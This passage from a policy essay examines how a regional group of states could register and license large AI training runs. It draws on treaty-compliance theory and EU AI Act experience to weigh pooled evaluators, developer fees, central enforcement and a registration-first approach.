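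States could review training runs the way some regulators jointly review medicines, with an evaluator from state A writing the first report, another from state B checking it, and each state issuing its own licence. They would need to work much faster than medicines regulators and would agree less on what to test, because they lack those regulators' decades of experience. They might also have more reason to disagree, since a government may hope to benefit from a risky training run by its leading AI company, whereas few governments benefit from approving a bad medicine.

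### Two explanations of non-compliance

Researchers in international relations disagree about why states fail to comply with agreements. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, and fail mainly because the rules are unclear, they lack capacity, or changing an economy or a bureaucracy takes time. In their view, deliberate cheating happens but is less common. They argue that because formal sanctions are costly and governments seldom use them, a treaty body should clarify the rules, make performance visible and help states that fall behind.

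In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accept that compliance is often high and enforcement rare, but they think this may be because states choose shallow commitments. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by breaking it, and the stronger the punishment must be to prevent that. High compliance with a shallow treaty is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

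The deterrence formula expresses a similar idea. If the gain from breaking a rule rises from €1 million to €500 million, a penalty that was ample before may become too weak. The two theories make these predictions for a regional agreement:

| | Registration | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Chayes and Chayes | Most missing or wrong entries result from unclear counting rules and understaffed registries. Guidance and technical help correct them. | Decisions are slow and inconsistent because too few authorities have qualified evaluators. Training and shared staff solve much of the problem. |
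| Downs, Rocke and Barsoom | Compliance is high because the duty costs little. That record does not show that licensing would work. | Members favour their own leading developers when a refusal would be expensive. Other members must be able to impose penalties. |

Real cases often contain evidence for both. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. It lacked the money to convert its factories, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The other parties supported international funding for the conversion, but they also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Production stopped at the end of 2000. It is unclear from this case whether the funding, which made compliance possible, mattered more than the restrictions, which made delay less profitable.

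The late appointment of national AI authorities fits Chayes and Chayes's explanation better. A government gains little by not naming a contact point, and many governments had to divide the work among existing regulators. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could answer that governments gave the task low priority because missing the deadline carried no immediate penalty. The European Commission may open infringement proceedings against a late state, but these take a long time to produce a fine.

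Ireland's record fits their theory better. It had the legal power to impose large fines and had completed the investigations, yet it imposed some of the largest fines only after pressure from other members. Ireland also depends heavily on the companies concerned for jobs and tax revenue. This does not prove favouritism, since lawyers can honestly disagree about a penalty, but extra staff alone would not have changed its draft decisions.

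For registration, a group should begin with the methods that Chayes and Chayes recommend: clear counting rules, a help desk and a published list of late members. For licensing, it should expect the problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe, because a refusal could deprive a member's most valuable company of a year's lead. The group could watch for that problem by comparing how often each member refuses or delays runs by its own companies and by foreign ones. With only ten to twenty models to consider, the comparison would take years to become informative, so the group could not wait for the results before giving other members a right to object.

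### Remedies

#### Pooled staff

Sharing specialists is the most direct remedy for a lack of expertise. A 40-person safety unit in each of the 27 EU members would require 1,080 specialists. A single shared unit of 150 would require about a seventh as many and would be almost four times the size of the present unit.

Pooling evaluators works only if members send good people. A government with three capable evaluators may want to keep them at home, and the AI Office already competes with the British institute for staff. The group should therefore pay the salaries itself, outside normal civil-service pay scales, and guarantee that evaluators can return to their old jobs. Mixed teams would also make members more willing to enforce the rules, because officials from C would find it harder to ignore a breach when colleagues from A and B had seen the same evidence.

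#### Fees on developers

Developers could pay for their own supervision, as banks supervised by the European Central Bank do. If each evaluator cost €150,000 a year, a unit of 150 would cost €22.5 million a year. Split among 15 advanced models, that would be €1.5 million each, less than 5% of the cost of renting the chips for the example run. Equipment and computing time for tests would add to the bill, but the developers could still afford it.

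A supervision fee based on training computation would be more reliable than one based on profit, because a fast-growing AI developer may have no profit. Under its Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large online platforms a supervision fee capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual profit. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. A new group can avoid that dispute by putting the fee formula in the agreement.

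Fees should not depend on whether the authority grants a licence, because that would give officials a financial reason to approve applications. Even a flat fee could leave an authority dependent on a handful of companies. If two of them moved their runs elsewhere, it might have to dismiss evaluators. A reserve fund or a minimum contribution from governments would reduce that risk. Fees do not make an authority more willing to enforce the rules, and they help it recruit only if it is free to raise salaries.

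#### Central enforcement above a threshold

The EU's division of work is sensible for large models. In the deterrence example, a central authority with a 60% chance of imposing the full fine would deter the developer in all three states with a single investigation. But if the central authority were as weak as C's, the developer could ignore the rule everywhere, and the better authorities in A and B could not help.

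A central body can also take on too much. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the AI Office now oversees AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large platforms and search engines. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office plans to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new systems under supervision. Unless a central body reserves a fixed number of posts for advanced models, urgent consumer complaints could take up the time of staff hired to examine large training runs.

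The group could keep national authorities as a backup. If a member sent the central body evidence of a breach, and the body neither opened a case nor gave written reasons for refusing within, say, 60 days, that member could investigate the developer itself. There would normally be only one investigation, but the central body could not quietly drop a case for political reasons. The EU has no such rule for general-purpose models. The rule would have to be narrow, or developers would face a second investigation whenever a member disliked the outcome of the first.

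#### Borrowed evaluators

An authority can hire outside experts for difficult tests, as the Commission may do under the AI Act, or ask another country's institute to help. This is the quickest way to get expertise, and it suits states that might see one large run every few years. The British institute could test a model for a group that lacked its own laboratory if the developer allowed it to share the results, or if the group's law required the developer to allow this.

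Outside experts cannot make the legal decision, and the authority needs enough knowledge of its own to judge their work. Most people with the right skills have worked for an AI developer or hope to, so the authority must check for conflicts of interest. Experts may also not be available in time. The EU appointed its scientific panel only in June 2026, according to The Indian Express, less than two months before enforcement began. A group that relies on borrowed evaluators should sign contracts with them before its rules take effect, and the contracts should require them to start work within a few days of a request.

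#### Starting with registration only

A regional group with little enforcement capacity can start with a registry and postpone licensing. A few officials could handle twenty entries a year and compare each one with cloud or electricity records. Searching for undeclared runs takes more people, but the group can expand that work gradually. Officials could also learn from the entries how often several developers would need a licensing decision at once.

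Governments that never intended to pay for evaluators could also use this approach as an excuse, pointing to the register as proof that they had acted. Under the AI Act, slow preparation by governments helped to justify postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which shows how easily one delay can lead to another.

The agreement should state what the authority must have before licensing begins and who pays for it. A group might require 40 qualified evaluators, a secure laboratory and three trial reviews completed within 60 days. It could set a deadline for members to provide these and require larger contributions from any member that is late. If members still miss the deadline, the group should continue to register training runs without licensing them, because developers and the public could mistake a licence granted without a proper review for evidence that the run is safe.
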